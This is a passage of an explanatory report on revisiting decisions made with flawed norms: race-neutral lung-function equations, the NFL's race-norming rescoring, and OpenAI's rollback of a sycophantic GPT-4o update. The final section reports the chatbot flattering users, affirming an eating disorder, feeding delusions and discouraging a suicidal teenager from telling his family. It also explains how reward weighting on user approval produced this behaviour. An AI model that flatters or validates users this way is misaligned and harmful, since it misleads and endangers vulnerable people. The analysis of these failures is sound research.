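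The C statistic averages over all possible cut-offs, so it can stay the same while millions of people cross a particular one. For most of these outcomes, the race-neutral equation at the usual lower limit of normal flagged more of the Black participants who had the outcome, but also more of those who did not. It did the reverse for White and Hispanic participants. Accuracy therefore gives little reason to prefer either equation, and the choice depends on which error is worse. A missed impairment is worse for a disability claimant and a false alarm is worse for a job applicant, so an equation that suits one tends not to suit the other.

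### Fitness for work and deployment

The armed forces test some service members' lungs before sending them abroad, and an abnormal result can put a deployment in doubt. Holley, Oweis and colleagues (2025), in *Effects from using a race-neutral prediction equation for interpreting spirometry*, rescored the tests of 1,632 active-duty service members from an earlier screening study. Abnormal results became more common among Black service members and less common among White and Hispanic ones.

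Military protocols would have sent only 155 of the 1,632 for a breathing test before deployment. In that group, the share with an abnormal result rose from 9.8 to 11.6 percent, or about three more people. This is a net change, so more people may have moved between normal and abnormal in each direction, and the group is too small to support firm conclusions about each race. Still, the result suggests that changing the equation affects few careers when doctors test only people they have a reason to test. Employers who screen every applicant are likely to see more results change between normal and abnormal.

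Federal rules require breathing tests for some workers exposed to silica or cotton dust, and for coal miners. A race-neutral equation could detect damage earlier in a Black worker, but it could also lead to that worker losing the job.

A percentage of the predicted value is also an odd way to judge fitness for a job. Because it adjusts for age and height, an older or shorter applicant can pass while breathing out less air, although fighting a fire takes the same effort from everyone. The race-specific equations added an adjustment for race. The Social Security Administration uses one standard for all races when it decides whether someone is too disabled to work, so the new equation changes little for its claimants. Khazanchi and colleagues connect the single standard to the 1974 finding that Black and White workers need about the same breathing capacity for the same exercise.

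### Disability ratings

Most US states refer to the American Medical Association's *Guides to the Evaluation of Permanent Impairment* when they compensate injured workers. A doctor uses the *Guides* to turn test results into a percentage of impairment, and the payment often depends on that percentage. A federal program for sick energy workers, for example, pays $2,500 for each percentage point, up to $250,000. In the lung chapter, breathing tests determine the class of impairment and override the patient's history and physical examination.

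The *Guides* first adjusted for race in 1984, when the second edition introduced a fixed adjustment for Black people. Employers and insurers benefited, because a lower norm meant fewer payouts. In the 1990s, the manufacturer Owens Corning tried to keep Black workers in Baltimore out of an asbestos lawsuit, arguing that they did not meet the race-specific criteria for impairment. It could cite the published standards of the ATS and the medical association. In March 1999, Judge Joseph Kaplan rejected the argument, reversing his own earlier guidance. The ATS did not recommend a race-neutral equation until 2023.

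The cut-offs in the *Guides* have a weak basis whichever equation is used. Khazanchi and colleagues found that the first version, from 1965, rated partial impairment by percentages of average lung function without giving a reason or citing any test of the method. Early studies found that exercise capacity overlapped greatly between people who applied for disability benefits and people who had jobs. Critics within the association published similar objections in 2000, and the association disbanded their committee before the next edition.

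Doctors treating patients don't have to base a decision on a borderline score alone. Jeffrey Sippel is a lung specialist at the University of Colorado, which switched to a similar race-neutral equation in 2022. He told Undark that he had seen no dramatic shifts, and a survey of about 250 patients there found little change in who qualified for a transplant. Nirav Bhakta, who co-chaired the ATS panel, replied that one number can decide a disability claim, because administrators read the level of impairment off a chart. A small change in the equation therefore probably matters more to disability claimants than to patients.

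### Lung cancer surgery and the VA's pause

Surgeons can cure some lung cancers by removing part of a lung, but only if the patient will be able to breathe well enough afterward. They use breathing tests to judge this, so a lower score can keep a patient from having the operation. A 2023 study in *JAMA Surgery* found that surgeons would be less likely to recommend lung cancer surgery to Black patients if they saw race-neutral results. Michigan Medicine's *Impacts of the removal of race-correction in lung pulmonary function tests* reports that the researchers asked surgical societies for new recommendations on who can safely have the operation.

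In *The Impact of Changing Race-Specific Equations for Lung Function Tests among Veterans*, Spece, Hee Wai and colleagues (2024) estimated the effect on 44,892 veterans with COPD at 21 VA facilities by counting how many met the cut-offs for three kinds of care under each equation. One was lung volume reduction, an operation that removes badly damaged tissue so that the rest of the lung works better. It is meant for people whose lungs already work poorly, so a lower score can help a patient qualify.

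| Projected change | Black veterans | White veterans |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible for lung cancer surgery | −11.1% | +8.1% |
| Eligible for lung volume reduction | +3.8% | −3.3% |
| Eligible for transplant referral | +1.2% | −0.9% |
| Monthly disability pay, for those affected | +$398 | −$589 |

The same new score could therefore bring a Black veteran with both COPD and lung cancer closer to qualifying for one lung operation and rule out another. The study counted who met a cut-off but did not track who had surgery. Sippel said that at Colorado a board of specialists weighs many facts before deciding on cancer surgery, which should reduce the effect.

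The VA had moved quickly to remove race correction from kidney-function results. List, Palevsky and colleagues (2023) describe a slower plan for lung function in *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms*. The national office would first analyze VA data and hold focus groups with veterans. They acknowledge that race correction had allowed some patients to have treatments that a lower score might have ruled out.

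Sporn and colleagues report that their Chicago VA hospital switched early, in August 2022. Their regional network unanimously approved the change in March 2023, and six of its eight facilities made it. Then the surgery study prompted a national pause in January 2024. David Au, a VA lung specialist who helped write both the veterans study and the 2023 plan, told Undark that the VA feared the change would "induce new health care disparities that the organization had already resolved."

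That is a serious reason for caution, since untreated lung cancer kills. But the old equation may also have overstated how well some Black patients would cope with losing part of a lung, and led surgeons to operate when they should not have. Neither Spece and colleagues nor Diao's team measured deaths and complications after surgery, and settling this requires that data.

Outside cancer care, the pause also left the old norms in place for diagnosis, transplant referral and disability pay, where they can work against Black veterans. NEJM's May 2026 podcast episode *Money and Misdiagnosis* describes how VA hospitals that began to drop race correction realized that the correction had also cost Black veterans money. The VA could have used the new equation everywhere and given surgeons a separate way to judge risk. Sporn and colleagues favored a similar approach, asking for better measures of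 fitness for surgery and of disability while the switch went ahead.

### Priority for a lung transplant

Until recently, the transplant network ranked lung candidates by a score that combined how urgently they needed a transplant with how much they were likely to benefit. For candidates with restrictive disease, the score included FVC as a percentage of its predicted value. Diao's team used the race-neutral equation to recalculate the scores of the 1,399 people on the 2020 waiting list.

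The new equation would have changed the scores of 632 candidates and moved another 611 up or down only because others had moved. Black and Asian candidates would have risen by an average of 21 places, shortening their expected wait by 4.3 days. White and Hispanic candidates would have fallen by an average of 4 places and waited about a day longer. The changes would have been much larger for a few people. A 72-year-old Black woman would have moved up 150 places and waited 4.6 weeks less, while a 61-year-old White man would have moved down 80 places and waited 2.5 weeks more.

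The network has since stopped using the breathing test (spirometry) to set priority, both in the 2021 version of the score and in the system that replaced it in 2023. Removing the whole measurement avoids a choice between norms, and this is workable if the ranking has other signs of how ill someone is. The equation still matters at an earlier stage, because doctors use breathing tests to decide whom to refer for a transplant.

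### Equations changed, cut-offs mostly did not

When the ATS recommended a race-neutral equation in 2023, Bhakta and colleagues wrote that a broader review of medical, employment and insurance decisions "must" accompany the change. A review is needed because the same percentage limit now corresponds to a different volume. For the two men at the start of this section, a limit of 70 percent used to mean 2.45 liters for the Black man and 2.87 for the White man. The new equation predicts 3.7 liters for both, so the limit is now 2.59. The fire association would have to lower the limit to 66 percent to keep the old threshold for Black applicants, and raise it to 78 percent to keep the old one for White applicants. Since it can't do both, it has to decide how much lung function the work requires.

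Little of that review seems to have happened. The ATS does not control the cut-offs and cannot enforce its own recommendation. "It's entirely up to the institution," Diao told the Association of Health Care Journalists.

The medical association made the clearest move. In July 2024 the editors of the *Guides* accepted a proposal from Khazanchi, Bhakta and a colleague to recommend GLI Global, but a year later the new text was not yet in print. The proposal changes the equation and leaves the classes of impairment for later. The change will not affect many states soon, because their laws name older editions of the *Guides*. Florida, Minnesota, New York and Wisconsin use their own lung ratings.

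In July 2025, some programs run by federal workplace and veterans' agencies still required race-based norms, and the agencies had changed neither the equation nor the cut-offs in those programs. Hospitals that kept race-based equations after May 2025, however, may be breaking the federal rule on discrimination in decision tools, according to Khazanchi and colleagues. Private insurers have announced no common policy, though a worse COPD grade can raise the price of life insurance.

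Surgeons were also still working out how to use the new equation. An August 2026 episode of the American Thoracic Society's podcast *ATS Assemblies & Sections* (2026) covered the problems of putting it into practice, with a focus on lung cancer decisions.

Sanja Stanojevic, who co-chairs the network that developed GLI Global, wants disability offices to stop relying on rigid cut-offs and to give more weight to how patients feel and function. This would help people whose results fall near a cut-off, and it makes sense because results depend on how hard someone blows. But officials adopted numerical cut-offs partly because examiners used to dismiss workers who reported breathlessness as fakers. A system that gives examiners more discretion would need some protection against such dismissals.

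### Past decisions

No agency, insurer or employer appears to have reopened past decisions based on race-specific lung norms. Many laboratories still have the original measurements in liters, so missing data are not the main obstacle.

An honest recalculation of lung results would lower many White claimants' disability ratings and raise many Black claimants' ratings, whereas the kidney look-back did not have to take anything away. Some Black firefighters hired under the old norm would also now fall below the standard. Few people would want to dismiss them after years of doing the job, and their record is better evidence of fitness than any lung-function percentage. Past decisions about surgery are even harder to correct, because a hospital cannot undo an operation or go back to when a tumor was curable.

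Lung candidates also had no accumulated credit to restore, because their priority depended mainly on how ill they were at the time, and waiting time only broke ties. Most of the people whom the old equation pushed down the list in 2020 have since had a transplant, died or left the list.

Disability pay is the best candidate for a look-back, because an agency can recalculate a rating and pay the difference, and money is not scarce the way kidneys are. Khazanchi and colleagues want doctors, medical societies and agencies to encourage disadvantaged patients to ask for a new rating, using the kidney policy as a model. If agencies acted only on request, mainly people who stood to gain would apply, and the agencies would not have to cut anyone else's benefits. Their costs would rise, and they would miss claimants who never heard about the error.

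They also suggest a transition period in which agencies accept race-specific results for a limited time, to spare people sudden cuts. But no single body could order either step, because states, federal programs and private insurers all handle lung ratings, and some of them still require the old equation. The kidney network had one list and one rule for all its hospitals. An agency also has no reason to look for the people it underpaid until it accepts that its norm was wrong.

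## Re-scoring brain-injury claims in the NFL settlement

One compensation program has already paid people it had wrongly turned down. The National Football League (NFL) settled thousands of lawsuits over brain injuries by agreeing to pay retired players with dementia and certain other diseases. For several years, the settlement program judged many Black players' cognitive tests against a lower standard than other players' tests. When the league and the players' lawyers dropped that practice, they also agreed to rescore old tests.

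Former players first sued the NFL in 2011, accusing its leaders of minimizing the risks of repeated brain injuries. The league admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to fund a 65-year program, which Judge Anita Brody of the federal court in Philadelphia approved in 2015. Payments range from $25,000 to $5 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Timely medical reports remain a challenge for NFL's concussion settlement program* (2025). The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania's *Class Action Settlement Agreement as of June 25, 2014* (2014) sorts cognitive impairment into levels. Players at Level 1 get medical treatment, counseling and drugs, while those at Level 1.5 or 2 get cash.

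### How the same score came to mean less decline

A player who files a dementia claim has to show that his mind has declined, but doctors rarely have a test from before his injuries. So they estimate his earlier level with an expected score, which is the average for healthy people like him. They measure the difference between his score and the expected one in standard deviations, as with the z-score in lung testing.

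Race-norming means using a lower expected score for Black people. Neuropsychologists, who test memory and thinking, have done this since at least the 1990s, often with published tables called the Heaton norms. *Neuropsychological test performance of former American football players* explains that a Black person must then score lower than a White person to count as impaired.

In this invented example, a test result counts as impaired if it is at least 1.5 standard deviations below the expected score, and the standard deviation is 8 points. The third row shows a single norm for everyone, halfway between the other two. The real program used a battery of tests.

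| Norm | Expected score | Impaired at | Player who scores 36 | Player who scores 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 44 | 32 or lower | Not impaired | Not impaired |
| White | 50 | 38 or lower | Impaired | Impaired |
| Single | 47 | 35 or lower | Not impaired | Impaired |

Under the old practice, both players qualify if they are White but not if they are Black. Under a single norm, one player qualifies and the other does not, regardless of race, so the change helps the first if he is Black and disqualifies the second if he is White.

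Race-norming began as a safeguard for people who score poorly because they went to bad schools, not because they are ill. A clinic that ignores this possibility will tell some healthy people that they have dementia. Katherine Possin, a psychologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told The Washington Times (2021) that the adjustment was a "Band-Aid solution" for social disadvantage, meant to prevent overdiagnosis. She objected that being Black does not itself lower anyone's score, and wanted researchers to measure the factors that do.

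As with lung tests, an error has different consequences when the same norms decide who gets paid. A norm that prevents false diagnoses of dementia in healthy people also keeps some people who are ill from being paid. Better data on the players could not fully settle which norm to use, because nobody can now measure how well a 57-year-old man could think at 22. Kidney researchers, by contrast, can check a formula against measured GFR.

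### From the lawsuit to new norms

Kevin Henry and Najeh Davenport, two Black former players, sued the league in August 2020. *'Race Norming' Blamed for Denying Payouts to Ex-NFL Players With Dementia* (Leigh, 2020) reports that NFL-approved doctors had found impairment equivalent to mild-to-moderate dementia in both men. Henry lost his claim after a second evaluation, when the race adjustment put his scores in the normal range for Black people. The league appealed Davenport's claim and asked for a recalculation with the Heaton norms.

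The league said it had never required race-norming. But it had appealed some Black players' claims when their scores were not adjusted for race, according to Axios' *NFL pledges to halt "race-norming" practice, review past brain injury cases* (2021). Doctors who knew that an unadjusted score might lead to an appeal had a strong reason to adjust scores, even if the written rules did not require them to.

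The players' own lawyer, Christopher Seeger, had not stopped the practice either. He had negotiated the settlement and had been the only lawyer representing the players as a class since 2019 (Brody 2022, *Explanation and Order*). He first defended race-norming, as the league did, but told ABC News "I was wrong" in June 2021.

The court dismissed Henry and Davenport's suit, but in an *Order* of March 8, Brody (2021) wrote that the court "remains concerned about the race-norming issue" and sent the league and Seeger's firm to another judge, David Strawbridge, to address it. In June the league promised to stop race-norming and to apply replacement norms to past claims as well as new ones.

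Strawbridge supervised months of confidential talks, which Henry and Davenport's lawyers later joined. *NFL, former players reach agreement to end race-norming in concussion settlement program* (Madden, 2021) describes the resulting 46-page agreement, which banned both Black and White race norms. The agreement also barred anyone from appealing a decision on the grounds that a doctor had not used race norms, as the league had done against Davenport. Brody gave final approval on March 4, 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *NFL Settlement of Race-Norming Claims Gets Final Approval* (2022).

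A panel of neuropsychologists designed the replacement. It included two women and three Black doctors, according to a league statement in Athletic Business' *NFL to End 'Race-Norming' in Brain Injury Settlements*. One member, Anthony Stringer, had recently retired from Emory University and chaired a committee on race in test norms for his profession's standards body, which called for an end to race-norming but warned that replacing it would be slow (ABC News' *Neuropsychologists call for elimination of race-norming in clinical tests*). The league funded the panel's work and would pay any resulting awards, so it had a financial interest in where the new norms were set. The court's supervision and the players' lawyers were the main checks on that interest.

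It is much less clear what the panel used in place of race. Madden reports that the long-term norms had to be "diagnostically accurate" and race-neutral, but does not list their inputs. The Heaton norms already adjusted for age, education and sex, so the simplest replacement would keep those three and give people who match on them the same expected score, whatever their race. Possin had proposed a more ambitious version that would account for literacy, languages, quality of schooling, childhood hardship and other influences on test scores. That would address the original worry about overdiagnosis more directly, but it would require information that old test records may not contain.

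The panel hoped to finish the long-term norms within a year of the agreement taking effect. Madden's account implies that rescoring would wait for those norms, but the first results came out only five months after Brody's approval. Either the panel finished early or the program used an interim version.

### What the rescoring changed

The program had denied 1,435 retirees' dementia claims by October 2021, according to Insurance Journal's *NFL to Offer to Changes to 'Race-Norming' Testing Formula* (2021). The automatic rescoring covered 646 Black men who had met the program's other testing requirements. The program's administrator reported the results in August 2022. The table combines figures from the Associated Press's *More Black NFL retirees win dementia cases in rescored tests* (2022) with The Philadelphia Inquirer's total of 308 newly qualified players.

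| Result after rescoring | Players | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Early to moderate dementia | 61 | Cash awards averaging over $600,000 |
| Milder dementia | 247 | Up to $35,000 in testing and treatment |
| No new award | 338 | None |

The Associated Press correctly reported that nearly half the men now qualified for dementia awards, but four in five of those who qualified got medical care instead of a large payment.

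These figures imply about $37 million in cash and at most $9 million in care. Before the rescoring, the Associated Press reported in *Judge approves fix to stem race bias in NFL concussion deal* that the changes could cost the league $100 million or more, and Madden's sources expected hundreds of millions. Later claims may have closed some of that gap, since thousands of other Black retirees could ask for rescoring or a new test.

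The 338 men who got nothing are harder to explain. According to the Associated Press, everyone in this first group would have qualified if he had been White. If so, the new norms must be stricter than the old White norms, like the single norm in the invented example. Alternatively, the AP's description may be too loose, and some of the men may have failed on other grounds. The Los Angeles Times (March 2022) reported on a Black player who had died at 57 and whose scores the program had adjusted for race. An official named Hoffman said the new formula would not have earned the player an award either.

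A stricter single norm would also make it harder for White players to qualify in future. The automatic rescoring avoided that problem for past claims because it covered only Black men.

Little has been reported since then about how many players benefited. In 2025 The Philadelphia Inquirer still gave the total as 308, the same number as in the first round, so either very few of the other retirees succeeded or the figure leaves them out. By then the program had paid more than $1.3 billion to 1,846 former players across all the diseases it covers.

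### Why the program could look back

The program had kept players' original test scores, so the administrator could apply new norms without retesting them. Every examiner had used the same tests and the same criteria for impairment, according to Brooklyn Law School's *NFL Concussion Settlement Five Years Later*, so one new method could work for everyone. Transplant hospitals, by contrast, had to search the records of many clinics and laboratories for old kidney results.

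The administrator also knew whom to check. Players had to register by August 7, 2017, and BrownGreer's *NFL Concussion Settlement* counts 20,573 registered class members, including relatives and representatives of players. (BrownGreer is the company that administers the program.)

The settlement agreement gives the court continuing authority over how the parties carry it out. Brody could therefore send them back to negotiate after the separate discrimination suit failed, without finding that anyone had discriminated. Kidney patients who sue over the race term, by contrast, have to prove intent to discriminate.

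The remedy was also easier because the settlement fund had no cap. An early version of the deal capped it at $765 million. Under that cap, more awards for Black players could have left less money for others, much as restoring waiting time to some kidney candidates moves others back. The parties later removed the cap, so the league pays for each new award without taking money from other players' awards.

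In June 2021, the same month as the league's pledge, the NFL's separate disability plans told their doctors to stop adjusting for race. The plans did not rescore earlier decisions (Beasley Allen's *NFL Players' Disability Class Case Receives Preliminary Approval* (2026)), although they too had old test scores. No court was supervising the plans at the time, and former players had to bring a new lawsuit in 2023.

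That suit produced a proposed deal in May 2026. Bloomberg Law's *NFL Benefit Plans Strike Deal Over Cognitive Test Race-Norming* (2026) reports that the plans would rescore tests taken by non-White players since 2012, using race-neutral methods negotiated by the two sides. A player the plans wrongly turned down in 2012 would have waited at least 14 years. The plans deny wrongdoing, and the parties do not know how many players will benefit. Judge Julie Rubin gave preliminary approval in June, for a class that players cannot opt out of, and set the final hearing for September 16. Beasley Allen, the firm leading the players' case, promises "complete relief" to everyone the adjustments affected, but nobody can judge that promise until the rescoring is done.

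### Complaints that remain

Men outside the first group of 646 had to ask for rescoring or a new test, and their illness could make that difficult. Advocates told the Associated Press that some players had become confused, isolated or homeless since registering. Amy Lewis, who had campaigned for the change with her husband, the former player Ken Jenkins, promised to "go looking for them." By then the couple were working with Seeger, whom they had once criticized, to tell players about the rescoring.

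Delay can also reduce a player's award, because potential awards shrink as players age. If the program dates a player's dementia from a new test, he may therefore receive less than he would from having his old one rescored. By May 2025 the average wait for an appointment had fallen to 134 days, but the special masters, the court-appointed officials who oversee the program, were still struggling to get doctors to submit their reports promptly.

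Other complaints have little to do with race. The program's doctors diagnosed former Philadelphia Eagles player Frank LeMaster with cognitive impairment in 2020, but they disagreed about its severity and the program rejected his claim. He repeated the evaluation and won $134,000 before legal fees. The last of the money arrived in March 2023, a few days after he died. His former teammate John Bunting described the program as "Delay, deny, hope you die." The NFL and BrownGreer strongly deny this.

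The Brain Injury Association of America's *Investigation Shines Light on Large Number of Claim Denials* (2025), citing a Washington Post investigation, accuses the administrator, BrownGreer, of rejecting claims that approved doctors had certified. BrownGreer points to the ten-year report in which the special masters praised it for trying to avoid both wrongful denials and wrongful payments.

The league has long argued that the program needs strict checks because some claims are fraudulent, and recent events support this. In June 2026 the special masters barred five law firms from handling further claims after finding that they had steered clients to doctors willing to diagnose Parkinson's disease regardless of symptoms. Johnson (2026), in *Law firms cheated in filing claims with NFL's $1 billion concussion settlement*, reports that the program had already approved 57 of these claims, worth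 more than $95 million. That is about twice what the first round of rescoring appears to have cost. Such fraud justifies checking diagnoses carefully, but it does not justify expecting lower memory-test scores from Black players.

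## OpenAI's withdrawal of a flattering version of GPT-4o

The value judgments in a chatbot are harder to find than the race norms behind the NFL players' test results, which researchers had published in tables. A chatbot's developers make many of these judgments during training, when they decide which answers to reward, and the finished model contains no single number that critics could point to, as they could with the race term.

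In April 2025 OpenAI got one of these judgments wrong in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. An update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, made the chatbot sycophantic, so it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It explained the mistake first in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then, much more fully, on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

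When a user asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential," according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). Some of the flattery was dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which ChatGPT supplied. OpenAI acknowledged that the updated model could also fuel people's anger and urge them to act on impulse.

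### How the reward went wrong

OpenAI starts with a model trained to predict text in a very large body of writing. It then trains the model to imitate good answers written by people or by other models. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model answers sample prompts, and each answer gets a score based on several reward signals, including whether it is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Training then makes higher-scoring answers more likely.

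Someone has to decide how much each signal counts. In this invented example there are only two signals, and an answer's total reward is its quality plus its approval multiplied by a weight:

| Answer | Quality | Approval | Total at a weight of 0.2 | Total at a weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 1.05 |

Training favors the accurate answer at a weight of 0.2 and the flattering one at 0.5, although the answers and the users' opinions of them are the same in both cases. The two answers tie at 0.4.

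The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the invented example, weakening the quality signal has the same effect as raising the weight on approval. Even with the approval weight at 0.2, the flattering answer scores higher once the weight on quality falls below half its earlier value.

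OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. Neither of the company's accounts gave the weights, so outsiders cannot check how much the ratings contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler diagnosis from inside the company, that the training had relied too heavily on exchanges users liked.

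In its first account, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily instead. OpenAI was reasonably treating the error as partly one of measurement. If users in the example rated the flattering answer a month later, after acting on it, and their approval fell from 0.9 to 0.3, that answer would lose at any weight.

But people can stay satisfied with an answer that has done harm. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment that Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford ran with 2,405 people. After one conversation with a flattering AI, participants were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize or make peace. They also trusted that AI more and were more eager to use it again. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologized or admitted fault fell from 75 to 50 percent.

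If a flattering answer leads a user not to apologize to a friend, the friend doesn't get to rate that answer. How much the friend's interests should count against the user's pleasure is a value judgment that more user ratings cannot settle. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, so by the company's own standards the training gave too much weight to immediate approval.

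### Why the update shipped

Before releasing the new model, OpenAI tested it on standard sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers of this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

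OpenAI's A/B tests rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These measure much the same thing as the signal that had distorted the training, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well. The tests could not show whether its answers were good for people.

Some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. However, the Times reported that the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and, according to three employees, opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection, but the warning seems to have been more specific than OpenAI implies.

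OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. Managers therefore had to choose between good metrics and the impressions of a few experts. They chose the metrics, a decision OpenAI later described as "the wrong call."

It promised several changes:

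- Problems with a model's behavior, including its personality, could block a release even when A/B results looked good.
- Sycophancy tests would become part of the release process.
- Hands-on testing would carry more weight in the final decision.
- Some updates would go first to volunteers who wanted to give feedback.
- The company would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

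Simon Willison, a programmer who had criticized OpenAI's first account as lacking detail, welcomed the second. Willison (2025) compared it to the report a company writes after a service outage, though this one concerned a fault in an AI's personality.

### What the rollback restored

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. Late on Sunday, to reduce the flattery quickly, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began a rollback to an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

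A rollback is fast because nobody has to work out which part of the model produces the unwanted behavior. But it can only restore an existing version, along with any faults it had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI restored a version from late March, known as GG, which was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering and annoying.

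GG was better at math, science and coding than earlier versions, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains by going back further. OpenAI said it had restored "more balanced" behavior, which was probably true compared with HH. It did not mention that it had accepted some flattery in exchange for ability, and that choice was another value judgment.

### People affected by earlier conversations

In March, a month before the withdrawn update, Altman and other OpenAI leaders began to receive strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died.

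Some of the worst cases happened outside the few days when HH was in use. Adam Raine, a California teenager, began talking with ChatGPT about suicide in March and died in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian with no history of mental illness, came to believe that he had discovered mathematics powerful enough to take down the internet. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025) dates his 21 days of delusion to May, after the rollback. A rival chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped him break free, according to Fortune (2025).

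The cases journalists reported cannot show how often this happened, or what would have happened to the same people without a chatbot. After August 2025, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07 percent of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These figures do not measure how many people the chatbot made ill.

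OpenAI does not appear to have contacted users about their conversations with the withdrawn version. It mentioned no such effort in either account, and it wasn't searching conversations for signs of distress at the time. The correction applied only to later conversations, and anyone who had already acted on bad advice had to learn of the problem from the news or the company's website.

A full look-back would be harder here than in the kidney or NFL cases, where an administrator can put an old blood result or test score into a new formula. OpenAI could give a user's first message to a better model, but the user's second message depended on the flattering reply, so nobody can reconstruct how the conversation would have gone. Without reconstructing any conversations, OpenAI could still notify people who had used ChatGPT on certain days that its praise and encouragement had been unreliable. A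 company that expects lawsuits may hesitate to send such a notice, since some kidney patients sued after learning of the error from theirs.

State officials have since asked for such notices. In December 2025, a coalition of 42 attorneys general sent a nonbinding letter to OpenAI and 12 other companies. The letter asked them to commit by January 16, 2026, to safety tests, recall procedures and clear warnings, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). MediaPost's *AGs To Big Tech* adds that the coalition wanted companies to notify users directly if they had been "exposed to potentially harmful sycophantic or delusional outputs."

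OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits by November 2025. In October 2026 eight states sued it on the same day, though many of their claims resemble those that states had brought against Meta (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The same week Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more private suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

### Removal, return and retirement

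OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. The new model was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Users complained about losing a flattering model, although user complaints in April had led OpenAI to withdraw an earlier flattering version of GPT-4o.

A student told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend." *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had "cried all morning." Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

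*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from those days. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 percent described depending on it for work. One person who used the model in a creative business called its removal without notice a huge blow. Posts that described a loss of choice in stronger terms were more likely to mention users' rights. The posts came from 381 accounts, so they don't show how common the protesters' views were.

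Users' attachment makes a model like this hard to withdraw. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested the protesters' complaint that GPT-4o's successors had lost their empathy, and rejected it. It interprets the protest as grief over a lost attachment, and cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. If that is right, protests are poor evidence that a model is good for its users. In a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This gives some reason for concern, although lonely or unwell people may also use a chatbot more.

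Some users objected for reasons other than grief. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37 percent cited trust or a continuing relationship, 29 percent cited users' rights, and 28 percent said that no replacement was as good. Among posts that made a demand, 46 percent wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42 percent wanted access to GPT-4o, and only 1 percent asked for compensation or a similar remedy. These percentages are approximate because GPT-4o mini sorted the posts and Wu has not finished checking its work against human judgments.

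Users who built their work around a model can fairly expect notice and time to adapt, even if the model was too flattering. This claim is weaker when delay puts other users at risk. In September 2025, OpenAI tried a compromise in which ChatGPT could switch to a different model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. This kept GPT-4o available while limiting its use where flattery could do the most harm, but it angered people who valued the model for those conversations. About a fifth of the posts that made demands in Wu's collection opposed this kind of interference with the model's behavior.

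On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that newer models now offered more warmth and more control over tone, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure may understate demand. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers, so if the company counted all users, most of them could not have chosen it.

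This time OpenAI gave users two weeks' notice and did not reverse its decision. Protest on X peaked around the retirement date. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users tried to build their own versions of the model. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, but on February 17 the company removed the version that followed ChatGPT's updates. The most recent unchanging version still available there dates from November 2024, before the updates that made the model so flattering.

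### Whether the flattery came back

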